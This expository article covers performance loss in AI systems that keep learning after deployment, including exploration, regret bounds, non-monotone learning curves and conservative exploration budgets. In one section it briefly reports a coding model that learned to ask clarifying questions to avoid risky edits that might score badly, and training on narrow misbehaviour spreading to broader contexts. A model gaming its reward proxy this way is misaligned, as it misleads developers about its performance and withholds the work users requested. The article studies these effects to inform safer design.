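# Temporary performance loss in deployed learning systems and the specification of correct outcomes

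## Background: systems that keep learning and the ways they can get worse

A deployed learning system is an artificial intelligence system in real use whose behaviour changes in response to the requests, corrections and results it encounters. Ordinary software, by contrast, behaves the same way until someone installs a new version. Developers want systems to keep learning because the world changes after training ends. Programming libraries change, for example, and companies adopt conventions that were not in the training data. But performance can also fall after release, sometimes for an hour and sometimes permanently, and a fall may be a step towards a better system.

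Suppose a programmer describes a change to a coding assistant, the assistant edits the files, and the programmer keeps, rewrites or discards the edit. The assistant learns from that response, counting a kept edit as a success. Its developer also tracks the share of edits that users keep, and so uses the same measure to train the assistant and to judge how well it is learning.

### How a system learns after release

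*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) classifies learning after release by what changes and how long the change lasts. The paper describes a system by its internal state z, which can include past exchanges, stored memories and the system's own parameters. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system, z never changes, so the same request always has the same distribution of answers. In a learning system, each exchange can update z, so that distribution may differ next week or in a copy that serves another customer.

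The shortest-lived kind of change lasts only for a single session. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, works from a context window, which is the text it can take into account at once, including the conversation so far. If a programmer mentions that the team writes dates with the year first, the assistant can follow that rule until the session ends, but the rule does not carry over to the next one. This kind of learning is widely used.

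A system can keep what it learns in one session by storing it for later ones. Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude remembers your project*, describes how its commercial coding assistant, Claude Code, does this. Every session starts with a fresh context window, but the model writes notes from the user's corrections, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes load at the start of each later session on the same project. The feature is on by default. ChatGPT also remembers details about its users, as Hornstein reported in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (2026). *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), by Engram, a start-up that works on memory for AI, describes text memory as the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge. Writing notes does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that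 determine what the model produces.

Changing the weights during use is a deeper form of learning, and general-purpose models still mostly lack it. When the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* in December 2025, no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. A month later, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) reported the same, but cautioned that outsiders can see little of how often developers update their models. The advances in autumn 2026 were more in research than in products. On 27 October, Behrouz and Mirrokni introduced a method for adding new knowledge to a model in Google Research's *The sleep framework* (2026), but still described deployed language models as "largely static". In November, Fan and colleagues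 (2026) published *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, in which a model edits its own parameters. According to a commentary of the same title by Downes (2026), the researchers gave the model a broken version and had it repair the error, and larger models made better repairs. This was a laboratory test with a known fault, so its conditions differed from those of a model updated by customer use over months.

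Limited commercial work on the weights has begun. Engram trains models on each customer's information. AI Engineer's profile *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* (2026) listed projects under development with the software firms Notion and Harvey, and a pilot for Microsoft 365, as of August. Narrower systems have gone further. The machine-vision company MVTec has developed a continual-learning feature for factories whose production conditions change, as Automation World reported in *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026). Social media feeds have adjusted to their users' interests in real time for years. *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), from the news site Transformer, offers them as a rough existing example of AI that learns continuously.

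Live use can also change the weights through frequent retraining and release. The developer collects users' responses, trains a new version on them, tests it and replaces the old one. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases from their definition of continual learning because such releases do not adapt continuously and autonomously to experience. That is reasonable for a model that changes twice a year, but it fits less well when the cycle is short. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cursor can ship a retrained version of its coding model as often as every five hours. At that pace, Friday's users work with a model that Monday's users have helped to shape, and for them the difference from continuous learning is small.

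As of December 2026, general-purpose assistants routinely learn within a session and through a store, and some products retrain within hours. Changing weights during use is still largely limited to laboratories, pilots and narrow systems. These methods can also be combined. Engram gave a model a fixed set of notes, then trained it to use them with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points across the company's own benchmarks.

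### Loss, regret and the standard of comparison

Whether a system has got worse depends on what one compares it with. The usual comparison is the *baseline*, the existing version or policy that the learning system is meant to improve on. For the coding assistant, the baseline might be last month's version, whose users kept 70 of every 100 edits.

A *temporary loss* is a fall in performance that the system recovers from as it keeps learning. Suppose the assistant trains on a new web framework, and the share of its database edits that users keep drops from 70% to 55%. If the share returns to 70% after two more weeks of learning, the loss was temporary. In a *lasting loss*, the share stays at 55% despite further learning. The two look identical on the day of the drop. Even a temporary loss harms users before the system recovers. If the assistant made 1,000 database edits at the lower rate, users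 discarded about 150 more than they would have with the old version.

*Exploration* means choosing an option that currently looks worse than another, to learn what it can from the result. For example, the assistant normally makes the smallest change that fixes a bug, but on some requests it also tidies the surrounding code to find out whether users keep such edits.

*Regret* is the total reward lost compared with always having taken the best option. Over T requests it equals

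R(T) = T × b − (m(1) + m(2) + … + m(T)),

where b is the expected reward of the best option and m(t) the expected reward of the option that the system chose at request t. If tidier edits would survive 80 times in 100 and the assistant goes on making minimal ones that survive 70 times in 100, its regret grows by one kept edit for every ten requests.

Regret is different from loss against the baseline. An assistant that improves from 70 to 75 when 80 was possible accumulates regret without ever falling below the version it replaced. A frozen system has no exploration losses but may still have very large regret, because it never learns which options are better.

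Invented figures can illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose the assistant will handle 10,000 requests, and 70% of its minimal edits are kept. Tidier edits would be kept either 60% or 80% of the time, but nobody knows which. The assistant could try the tidier style on the first 100 requests, then use whichever style did better for the rest. The trial loses about 10 kept edits if the tidier style is worse, while skipping it forgoes 1,000 if the tidier style is better. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the tidier style is better exceeds roughly 1%. This slightly overstates the case for the trial, because 1–2% of the time the worse style would come out ahead by luck, and the assistant would then use it for the other 9,900 requests. Allowing for that raises the break-even chance to 2–3%, which is still low. The weaker assumption is that all failures are equally bad, so that an edit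 that wipes a customer's database counts the same as any other edit that isn't kept.

An *outcome specification* states, explicitly or implicitly, which results count as correct. The assistant's developer might say that a correct edit does what the programmer asked, breaks nothing else and leaves code that colleagues can maintain. A *proxy measure* is a quantity that the developer records and rewards in place of the outcome they want, such as whether the edit is still in the files a day later. The developer uses the proxy because it is easy to collect and available quickly, whereas judging whether code is maintainable takes an experienced reader and perhaps a year.

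### Why a score falls

Suppose the share of kept edits drops from 70% to 61% over a week. At least three things could have caused the drop, alone or together.

The assistant may have been exploring, in which case nothing inside it has deteriorated. It can still work the old way, but it tried something else on some requests, and its score on the rest is unchanged. The overall score fell because the assistant was gathering information, which can be worth the temporary loss, as in the calculation above. The loss may not be justified if the developer could have got the same information from a simulation or from volunteers, or if the assistant experimented on a hospital's code. The loss falls on the users who happened to receive the trial edits, while the benefit goes mostly to other users later.

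Or the update may have disturbed abilities the assistant already had. A neural network spreads what it has learned across all its weights, so training that adjusts them for a new web framework also changes weights that its database skills depend on. Researchers call the severe form catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer, they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it persists in large language models. Developers reduce it by mixing old material into the new training data, or by freezing the main weights and training a small set of additional ones, though the second method works poorly for large changes of skill. The damage can also appear in behaviour that seems unrelated to the training. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that began to mention goblins more often after its developer rewarded it for a "Nerdy" conversational personality, and cases where training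 on one narrow kind of misbehaviour led to misbehaviour in broader contexts.

Stored notes can do similar harm without any change to the weights. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two contradictory written instructions, and that it follows long instruction files less consistently. One outdated note about how to run the tests could spoil a week of the assistant's work. Notes are easier to repair than weights, however. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a harmful document can be deleted, while nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. A developer can restore an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the model, but this also erases everything useful that the model has learned since.

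The developer can often keep losses from the update away from users, unlike losses from exploration. It can train a shadow copy that serves nobody, let performance dip and recover there, and release a checkpoint only once it has passed its tests. Jackson and colleagues test each new version before release for this reason. The tests will miss a decline on tasks they do not contain. This approach also works only if the system learns before the new version serves users. When the assistant learns from a correction in the middle of a session, the developer cannot test the change first, and the person who made the correction is exposed to any resulting loss in performance.

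The assistant may also not have got worse, and the measure may have stopped tracking the outcome. Suppose that last month it handled 1,000 routine requests and users kept 700 of the edits. This month it handles the same number of routine requests, and users keep 720. But programmers have also begun to trust it with harder work, and it completes 200 of their 500 difficult requests to their satisfaction. The overall share has fallen from 70% to 61% (920 of 1,500). A developer who saw only the total might conclude that the update had failed and restore the old version, which was worse on routine work and which programmers had not trusted with difficult requests.

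The same weakness can hide a real decline behind a steady or rising score, for example when users keep edits they have not read. A model can also learn to avoid situations where it might score badly, as Cursor's did when it asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Sometimes the problem is the outcome specification itself, and a better proxy would not help. Suppose a programmer asks only for a bug fix and discards the edit because the model also tidied the code, but her colleague, who has been asking for such tidying for months, would have kept it. The edit is recorded as a failure, but whether it was one depends on whose view of a correct edit counts, and the developer may never have decided that.

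The fall from 70 to 61 is therefore not enough to justify either waiting or returning to the old version. Can a system learn in use without any loss? Where losses occur, how large are they, how long do they last, and who bears them? Who can tell whether a loss is acceptable when the people affected may disagree about what the right result would have been?

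## Proofs that some loss is unavoidable, and where it is not

Whether a deployed system can learn without any loss of performance depends largely on how it gets information. A system that can learn about an option only by choosing it must sometimes choose worse options, and a 1985 theorem quantifies how often. A system that receives the information regardless of what it chooses doesn't need to choose worse options to learn. Its updates can still make it perform worse, but for a broad class of learners, a developer can prevent this on average.

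### Steering and probing

The idea that learning involves some loss of performance comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that uses feedback from measurements to keep machines and industrial processes on course. In articles published in 1960 and 1961, the Soviet engineer Feldbaum pointed out that a controller that does not fully know the system it controls must both steer the system towards the goal and probe it, disturbing it to find out how it responds. Feldbaum called this dual control.

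Suppose a controller must keep a room at 20 degrees with a heater of unknown power. If the room is already at 20 degrees, leaving the heater off is best for the temperature, but the controller learns nothing about the heater. A short burst of heat would reveal the heater's power but make the room too warm for a while. An ordinary adaptive controller updates its estimates using only past measurements, while a dual controller also accounts for what its next action will let it measure, as *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains. Calculating the ideal balance between control and probing is generally intractable, so engineers use approximations.

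A good dual controller does not probe all the time. In a simulation from *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026), the controller of an unstable system did nothing for the first three time steps because exploration was not yet worthwhile. It then randomised its signal for one step and quickly learned the unknown parameters.

Probing sometimes has no value. Under the formal condition given in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), a control has no "dual effect" if the uncertainty left after each measurement does not depend on earlier control signals. If the heater's power is known and the thermometer is equally precise at every temperature, a burst of heat gives the controller no information that it would not get anyway. The controller can then act on its best estimate and ignore the uncertainty.

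### The price of telling two worlds apart

Statisticians study the same conflict in a simpler setting, the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round the learner picks one option, or arm, and sees only that option's reward. To calculate the regret after T rounds, take the gap in average reward between each worse option and the best one, multiply it by the number of times the learner picked that option, and add up the results. The minimum regret therefore depends on how often a learner must try the worse options.

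Suppose users keep 80% of a coding assistant's edits in its established style, and the assistant does not know whether they would keep 70% or 81% of its edits in an alternative style. Its results with the established style would be the same in either case, so it can only find out by trying the alternative. If the true figure is 70%, users will on average keep fewer of its edits during those trials.

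The number of trials depends on how much each one reveals. The measure for this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for success rates p and q equals

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is zero when the rates are equal and grows as they move apart. In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved that, for any learner that does well on every problem of this kind, the expected number of trials N(T) of a worse option with success rate p satisfies

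lim inf N(T) / ln T ≥ 1 / kl(p, p*) as T → ∞,

where p* is the success rate of the best option. They also gave a rule that reaches this limit. As Ren and Zhang (2024) recount in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, other researchers later extended the bound to more general rewards and to reinforcement learning, where actions also affect the situations that follow.

Here kl(0.7, 0.8) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.028, so the assistant must try the alternative about 35.5 × ln T times. Over a million requests, that is roughly 490 trials. Each loses a tenth of a kept edit on average, so together they lose about 49 kept edits out of some 800,000. If the alternative's success rate had been 90%, a system that never tried it would have lost 100,000 kept edits.

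Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, give a short proof built on the two worlds. Let a be the expected share of rounds that the learner spends on the alternative when its true rate is 70%, and b the share when its true rate is 81%. Then

N(T) × kl(0.70, 0.81) ≥ kl(a, b).

The left side measures the evidence the learner has gathered, and only trials of the alternative add to it. The right side measures how differently the learner behaves in the two worlds. A good learner makes a close to 0 and b close to 1. It uses the incumbent so rarely in the 81% world that the right side grows at least about as fast as ln T. Because the left side can't be smaller than the right, N(T) must grow too. Replacing 81% with rates ever closer to 80% gives the Lai–Robbins figure.

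The logarithm arises because a wrong conclusion loses more kept edits the longer the system will run, which justifies more trials. After 100 trials, a 70% option still has about a 1% chance of having scored above 80%. If the assistant then adopted it for the rest of a million requests, it would lose about 100,000 kept edits, so the expected loss is about 1,000. Another 390 trials would lose only 39 kept edits and make the mistake extremely unlikely.

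When the difference between the options is smaller, each trial of the worse one loses less, but the total loss is larger. If the alternative succeeds 79% of the time, the divergence falls to about 0.0003, and the formula gives about 45,000 trials in a million rounds, for a total loss of about 450 successes. A developer who expects only small improvements should therefore expect longer periods of loss.

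The result also implies that loss against the baseline, as distinct from regret, is unavoidable only when the incumbent is the best option, which nobody can know in advance. In that case, the loss equals the regret, and every trial of the alternative lowers expected performance below the old version's. If the alternative is better, the trials raise performance from the start.

### What the lower bound assumes

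The theorem covers only learners that do well whatever the success rates are. Formally, the number of times they pick a worse option must grow more slowly than any power of T, on every problem in the class. The bound therefore does not apply to a frozen assistant that always uses the incumbent, which has no regret in the 70% world but regret that grows without limit in the 81% world. Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui (2011), in *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies*, also proved that no general logarithmic bound holds if the only requirement is that the average regret per round tends to zero. So a developer can explore less by accepting a worse result in some of the possible worlds.

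Trials are still needed even if years of data fix the incumbent's rate at exactly 80%, because the two worlds in the proof differ only in the alternative. Knowing that no option can exceed 80% would help, since that rules out the 81% world. Garivier and colleagues note that the bound then no longer applies, and that earlier work found strategies whose regret stays bounded when the learner knows the best achievable reward. An assistant whose users kept every edit would have no reason to experiment, at least on this measure.

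The bound is also asymptotic. It describes how N(T) grows as T goes to infinity, so 490 is not a strict minimum for a million rounds. Garivier and colleagues show a six-option problem in which the regret of a standard algorithm, Thompson sampling, stays below the bound unless T is extremely large. They also prove that regret grows almost linearly at first, when the learner has too little data to tell the options apart. With rates of 80% and 79%, any strategy that is always at least as good as random choice at picking the best option must spend at least 100 of its first 400 rounds on the worse one. Logarithmic growth starts later, and may never start in applications with many options.

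Expected regret also has a lower bound when the number of rounds, T, is fixed. For every strategy with K options and rewards between 0 and 1, there is some problem on which the expected regret is at least √(KT)/20, provided T is at least K. With two options and a million rounds, this is about 71. But the bound applies to a problem chosen to be hard for that strategy, with two success rates very close together, and the strategy may do much better on other problems.

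Like the earlier calculation with 10,000 requests, all these results count every failure the same, so 49 users who each lose one edit count the same as a single user who loses 49. The results also assume that the learner can try again after each failure. When mistakes are irreversible, exploration itself needs limits.

### Why exploration does not end

Lai and Robbins assumed that success rates never change, and under that assumption a learner explores less over time. In the 80/70 example, a learner that follows the formula tries the alternative about 466 times in the first half-million rounds and only about 25 times in the second, or once every 20,000 rounds. If a new version of a programming library makes the alternative much better at round 600,000, the learner may take a very long time to detect the improvement because it rarely tries that option. It would detect a decline in the incumbent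 sooner, since it uses the incumbent in almost every round.

*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) compares a learner's regret R in an unchanging world with its regret in one where a worse option becomes the best for a limited period, at a time the learner does not know. Over the relevant range, the regret in the changing world is at least C × T/R, where T is the length of the run and C depends on the rewards. A learner that loses less while nothing changes can therefore lose more when something does. The standard upper-confidence-bound method has regret that grows like ln T in a stable world, so its regret under change can be of order T/ln T, which is almost proportional to T. No method can keep both regrets below the order of √T. This is far above ln T, so a learner that must be ready for change has to explore much more.

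Old data can also delay a method's response to change. In one of the paper's simulations, three options began with success rates of 50%, 30% and 40%. The third rose to 90% at round 3,000 and fell back to 40% at round 5,000. The standard method, which picks the option with the highest plausible success rate, found the improvement quickly because it was still uncertain about that option. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the 50% option, because an average over 2,000 rounds at 90% needs another 8,000 rounds at 40% to drop to 50%.

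One remedy is a sliding-window learner, which uses only the most recent results, so it becomes uncertain again about options it has neglected and retries them. If the developer knows the run length T and the number of changes in advance, and that number stays fixed as T grows, the regret is within a factor of about √(ln T) of the best possible. If changes keep arriving at a constant rate, the guarantee allows regret to grow in proportion to T, so the average loss per step may not shrink.

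Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption that learning ends. In conventional theory, a learner approaches a fixed target and its regret per step falls to zero. A continual learner may have no fixed target, and its memory and computing power are limited, so it has to discard some information to make room for more. Regret then typically persists, and limited capacity can make constant adaptation worthwhile even in an environment that does not change. In this framework, forgetting information does no harm if that information never becomes useful again.

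A system can have persistent regret without repeatedly dropping below the baseline. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts tomorrow's electricity price. It may always fall short of a perfect forecaster, but it gains nothing from making a bad forecast on purpose, because the market reveals the price the next day whatever the system predicted.

### When the information comes free

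The price forecaster can check every forecast it might have made, including those of rival methods. Learning theorists call this full or counterfactual feedback, as opposed to bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the result of its own choice. With full feedback, every round in the two-worlds argument adds evidence about the alternative, whichever option the system uses. The system could therefore collect the example's 490 observations in the first 490 rounds, without serving the alternative to anyone.

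The developer of a coding assistant can reduce the need for exploration by having a shadow copy write a second edit for the same request. The developer runs the project's tests on both edits and shows the user only the one from the established version. The tests show whether the hidden edit works but not whether the programmer would have kept it, so the method removes the need for exploration only if passing the tests is the outcome the developer wants.

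Differences between users can also supply the information. Suppose experienced programmers prefer minimal edits and beginners prefer tidier ones. A greedy learner, which always picks the option it currently estimates to be best, will give minimal edits to some users and tidier edits to others, so it collects data on both styles without ever giving a user the style it estimates to be worse.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that this can be enough. In their model, a vector X describes each user, and the expected reward of option i is a weighted sum of the user's characteristics, Xᵀβᵢ, with unknown weights βᵢ. Their main condition, covariate diversity, requires that for every vector u the matrix

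E[XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}]

has a smallest eigenvalue above some fixed positive number. Put less formally, if one divides the users into two groups by any weighted sum of their characteristics, according to whether it is positive or negative, both groups must still vary in every respect. With two options, a greedy learner divides its users in just this way. Each option then receives a varied group, and the learner can estimate both sets of weights.

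Under this condition the greedy learner's regret grows like ln T, the best possible order for the problem. The proof also assumes two options, users who arrive independently from one unchanging population, and not too many users for whom the options are almost equally good. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that in a related model, under diversity conditions, greedy choice nearly matches the best regret rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem. Some regret remains because early estimates are wrong and some users receive the worse option by mistake. But the system never deliberately sacrifices one user's result to benefit later users, which is why Bastani and colleagues consider such methods attractive for medicine.

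The covariate diversity condition fails if the reward model contains a constant term, which makes an option better or worse for every user alike. A learner could then estimate that one style suits everybody and stop using the other, as in the 80/70 example, and diversity among the users would not correct the error. Bastani and colleagues show that without covariate diversity, or with more than two options, the greedy learner still finds the best policy with some probability, but it may also settle on a worse one and lose in proportion to T. In a known example from pricing, a seller who always charges the price that currently looks best can get stuck at an "uninformative price", where further sales never reveal the error.

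Their practical answer is an algorithm called Greedy-First, which starts without exploration and tests whether its estimates are improving at the expected rate. If some option has not received a varied enough group of users, the algorithm switches to a method that explores. They also cite a study by Bietti and colleagues of 524 public datasets, in which the greedy learner had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400. This is good evidence that many standard methods explore too much. But a developer does not know in advance whether a new service resembles those 400 datasets or the rest, so testing first and exploring only where the test fails seems the more defensible default.

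### Why more data can make a learner worse

None of these arguments is about whether the update itself can cause damage. That question applies even to a system that doesn't choose its data and retrains on all the examples it has received so far. In *Open Problem* (2019), Viering, Mey and Loog asked formally whether a learner's expected performance improves when its training set grows by one example. A learner is called monotone if its expected error never rises as examples are added.

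Many ordinary learners can get worse on average when given more training data. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, proved this for several standard methods that choose the model with the lowest training error, including least-squares regression without a constant term. One of their examples has two kinds of data point. The common kind has input 0.1 and output 1. The rare kind, with probability one in 100,000, has input 1 and output 1. The learner fits a straight line through the origin, so it cannot match both.

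A line fitted only to common points has slope 10 and predicts them perfectly. A single rare point pulls the slope down sharply, which makes predictions for the common points worse. Each additional example adds another chance of drawing a rare point, while the common examples reduce that point's influence only slowly, so at first the chance of damage grows faster than the damage shrinks. According to the formula, the expected squared error rises from about 0.00082 with one training example to about 0.00101 with 99, an increase of nearly a quarter, and then falls.

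Waiting for a larger dataset does not solve the problem in general. If the common input is 0.01, the peak moves to about 7,000 examples. Loog and colleagues proved that for these learners there is no training-set size beyond which improvement is certain for every data distribution. Regularisation, a standard way to keep a model from following its data too closely, does not always help either. In one of their examples, it caused a rise in error that did not occur without it. The usual guarantees of learning theory also allow such rises. They set an upper bound on the error that falls as data accumulate, but the error can rise while staying below that bound.

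Their constructions require a model that cannot represent the world correctly, such as one straight line for two incompatible points. When the model does fit, the loss can be avoided. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) proves that maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting a probability distribution, is monotone for normally distributed data with unknown variance, which settles a question left open in 2019. Each new example helps, though less than the one before. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found the proofs. The result assumes that the data follow a normal distribution, and developers of deployed systems can seldom be so sure of their models.

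It was long unclear how often this happens outside constructed examples. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) reported that many practitioners dismissed the problem as artificial, but noted that nobody had shown it to be absent in practice. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves on real classification datasets, has since shown that significant rises in error are common for some learners. Rescaling the input data can reduce some of these rises. A drop in performance after retraining therefore does not by itself show that the new data were bad or that the developer made a mistake.

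### Turning any classifier into a monotone one

One safeguard is to keep the old model until the new one has proved better. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) gives a procedure that compares the two on data held back from training and replaces the old model only if a statistical test finds a significant improvement. With high probability, the error then never rises. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) points out that a learner with this safeguard may improve more slowly, and asks whether that trade-off is inevitable.

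*Monotone Learning* (Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues, 2022) proves that any classification algorithm can be converted into a monotone one, without access to its inner workings, and bounds the resulting error. The theorem applies when the system assigns each input to one of a fixed number of categories and every wrong answer counts the same. With m examples, the converted learner's expected error is at most that of the original with some number of examples between about m/30 and m, plus a term of order √(ln m / m) that shrinks to zero as m grows.

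The conversion trains the original algorithm on growing portions of the data and compares each new model with the current one on fresh examples. A finite test sometimes picks the wrong model, which can raise the expected error. Suppose the current model has an error rate of 20%, the new one 25%, and the test wrongly prefers the new one 5% of the time. The expected error rises to 20.25%. Bousquet and colleagues prevent this rise by deliberately making early models slightly worse. They add random errors to the answers and reduce them as the data grow. If this noise raises both error rates by one percentage point at first and by half a point at the next stage, the expected error falls from 21% to 20.75% despite the occasional wrong switch. A further step ensures that the model is right at least half the time in a two-category problem, since otherwise random changes to its answers could improve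 it.

Such a guarantee can require a lot of data in practice. Kam (2023), in *Towards a Linear-Data Monotone Wrapper Algorithm for Machine Learning Algorithms*, calculated that the method reserves about 86% of the data for checking. In a simple problem with three categories, it needed at least 38,229 examples before it could replace an initial model that put everything in one category, even with a perfect candidate available. Without the wrapper, the learner reached a good solution far earlier. For a small customer with a few thousand corrections a year, the guarantee would effectively stop the system from updating.

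The theorem is consistent with Lai and Robbins because it assumes that correctly labelled examples arrive regardless of what the system does, so the system does not need to explore. It also assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. A coding assistant's data violate this second assumption when its users move to a new web framework or change their requests in response to what it does well.

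Its guarantee is also an average, taken over all the training sets the learner might have received and over all types of input. An individual system can therefore still get worse after an update. Monotone learning also allows the assistant's overall error rate to fall from 20% to 19% while its error rate on database edits, a tenth of its work, doubles from 20% to 40%.

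## Proofs about limiting the loss

A developer can limit how much a system loses while it explores. Researchers call this conservative exploration and have proved that the limit adds little to the total regret. Their proofs assume that the recorded reward is the outcome the developer wants and that the system can recover from a bad choice. If one mistake can ruin all later results, no learner can be sure of doing well by trial and error alone. The guarantees for that case depend on a mentor who shows the system what to do.

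### A budget for exploration

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company looking for a web page that earns more than its current one. The company needs cash to operate, so it cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. Ordinary bandit algorithms experiment most at the start, when they have the least data, and could take revenue below that limit long before the company gained from a better page.

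Let μ₀ be the baseline's expected reward per round and μ(s) the expected reward of the option that the learner chooses in round s. The constraint is

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t, for every round t.

The developer chooses α, the share of the baseline's reward that the system may lose, because the mathematics does not determine it. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) treats α as a measure of how much risk a manager will accept. The limit applies in every round, since a limit on only the final total would let the company earn nothing for weeks, as long as it made up the shortfall by the end.

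Every baseline round widens the gap between the two sides by α × μ₀, and a round that earns nothing narrows it by (1 − α) × μ₀. If α is 5% and the baseline earns 1 per round, the gap is 50 after 1,000 baseline rounds. Each exploratory round might earn nothing and narrow the gap by 0.95, so the learner can safely explore for at most 52 rounds. If all 52 earned nothing, the total would be 1,000, just above the required 0.95 × 1,052 = 999.4. A 53rd such round could break the limit, because 0.95 × 1,053 is 1,000.35. At this α, the learner needs 19 baseline rounds for every round that it might lose completely.

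Trials that produce some reward use less of the budget. If users keep 80% of the coding assistant's established edits, a 5% limit on the loss sets the threshold at 76%. A style whose edits are kept 70% of the time uses 0.06 of a kept edit from the budget per trial. One whose edits are kept 78% of the time adds 0.02 to the budget per trial, even though it is worse than the baseline.

These rates are unknown in advance, so Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, budgets for the worst plausible case. In each round, it calculates a range of plausible average rewards for every alternative and proposes the option whose range has the highest upper end, as the standard upper-confidence-bound method does. It then calculates a pessimistic budget by valuing the proposed trial and all past trials at the lower ends of their ranges, adding the rewards from baseline rounds, and subtracting (1 −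 α) × μ₀ × t. If the result is zero or more, the algorithm tries the proposed option. Otherwise, it uses the baseline, which builds up the budget, and checks again in the next round.

The lower end of the range for an untested style starts at zero, so the assistant makes at least 19 baseline edits before its first trial. The lower end rises as results arrive. Once the assistant is confident that users keep at least 60% of the tidier edits, each trial, including earlier ones, counts as a loss of 0.16 of a kept edit instead of 0.76. Exploration therefore starts slowly and speeds up if the alternative proves tolerable. The developer sets the probability, such as 99%, that the limit holds in every round.

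This caution delays learning, which adds to the regret. For K alternatives over n rounds, the regret is at most of the order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the regret of the same kind of learner without a limit, and the second is the price of the limit. Halving α doubles the second term, but over a long run the first outgrows it. A cruder method uses only the baseline until it has saved enough for the worst case and then explores freely. Its guarantee is worse by a factor of about 1/(αμ₀), which is 25 for the coding assistant. Wu and colleagues also proved that any learner that obeys the limit must have regret of at least the order K/(αμ₀) on some problem, even if the limit applies only to the final total.

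Keeping within the limit adds less loss if the baseline is already close to the best option, since each extra baseline round then loses little. It adds the most when the limit is very strict for the length of the run. With α at one in a million and a million requests, the limit would allow only about one completely failed trial, and the assistant would learn almost nothing.

The increase in regret from limiting the loss also depends on how the learner gets information. Wu and colleagues point to earlier work showing that a learner with full feedback, like the electricity-price forecaster, can keep its loss against the baseline below a fixed amount, however long it runs, with essentially no increase in its regret against the best option.

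Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) found in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* that, in practice, much of the extra regret under a loss limit comes from pessimistic estimates and little from the limit itself. In their simulation, a learner that could see its true budget had almost the same regret as one with no limit, while Conservative UCB did much worse. They made two changes. First, their algorithm estimates past reward from the total it received, which is more precise than adding up pessimistic figures for each option. Second, when the most promising option is too risky, it looks for another that passes the check and might still beat the baseline. In tests on 70 simulated problems with ten options and a 5% limit, the changes cut regret by about half even on the problem where they helped least.

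### Losses that the total hides

A limit on the total loss does not control who bears it. In the example, after 1,000 users get the baseline, the next 52 could all get nothing and the total would still be within 5% of the baseline's. If those 52 requests came from one customer, that customer would bear the whole loss. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, raise this problem for medicine and education. Existing algorithms build up a budget by running the baseline and then explore for an entire episode, which may be one patient's treatment or one student's course.

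How well the limit protects each person depends on the period over which the system may offset losses with gains. That period is longest if someone checks the total only at fixed dates, such as a manager who reviews the results every few days. In Garcelon and colleagues' version, the system may run a trial if it could still meet the limit by using the baseline until the next review. With a 5% limit and a review every 1,000 rounds, it could open with 50 rounds that earn nothing and then use the baseline for the other 950. If the reviews are far enough apart, the extra regret disappears. But if a review can come at any time, the system must meet the limit in every round to be sure of passing. An overseer can therefore get continuous protection from unannounced checks, provided that the developer designs the system to pass them.

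Even the running total is hard to control when choices have delayed effects. In reinforcement learning, an action can earn a normal reward now but leave the system in a state where later rewards are low. For example, the coding assistant might reorganise a project's files, and users might keep the edit even though the new layout makes later work harder. Returning to the old editing style would not restore the old layout, so a baseline round may then add nothing to the budget.

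*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) compares the expected reward of the sequence of policies that the system has used with the baseline's expected reward from the same starting point. It uses expected rewards because even the best policy can have a run of bad luck, so no system can guarantee that the rewards it actually receives will keep up with the baseline's. An allowance for luck would have to grow like √t, which would make the limit looser over time.

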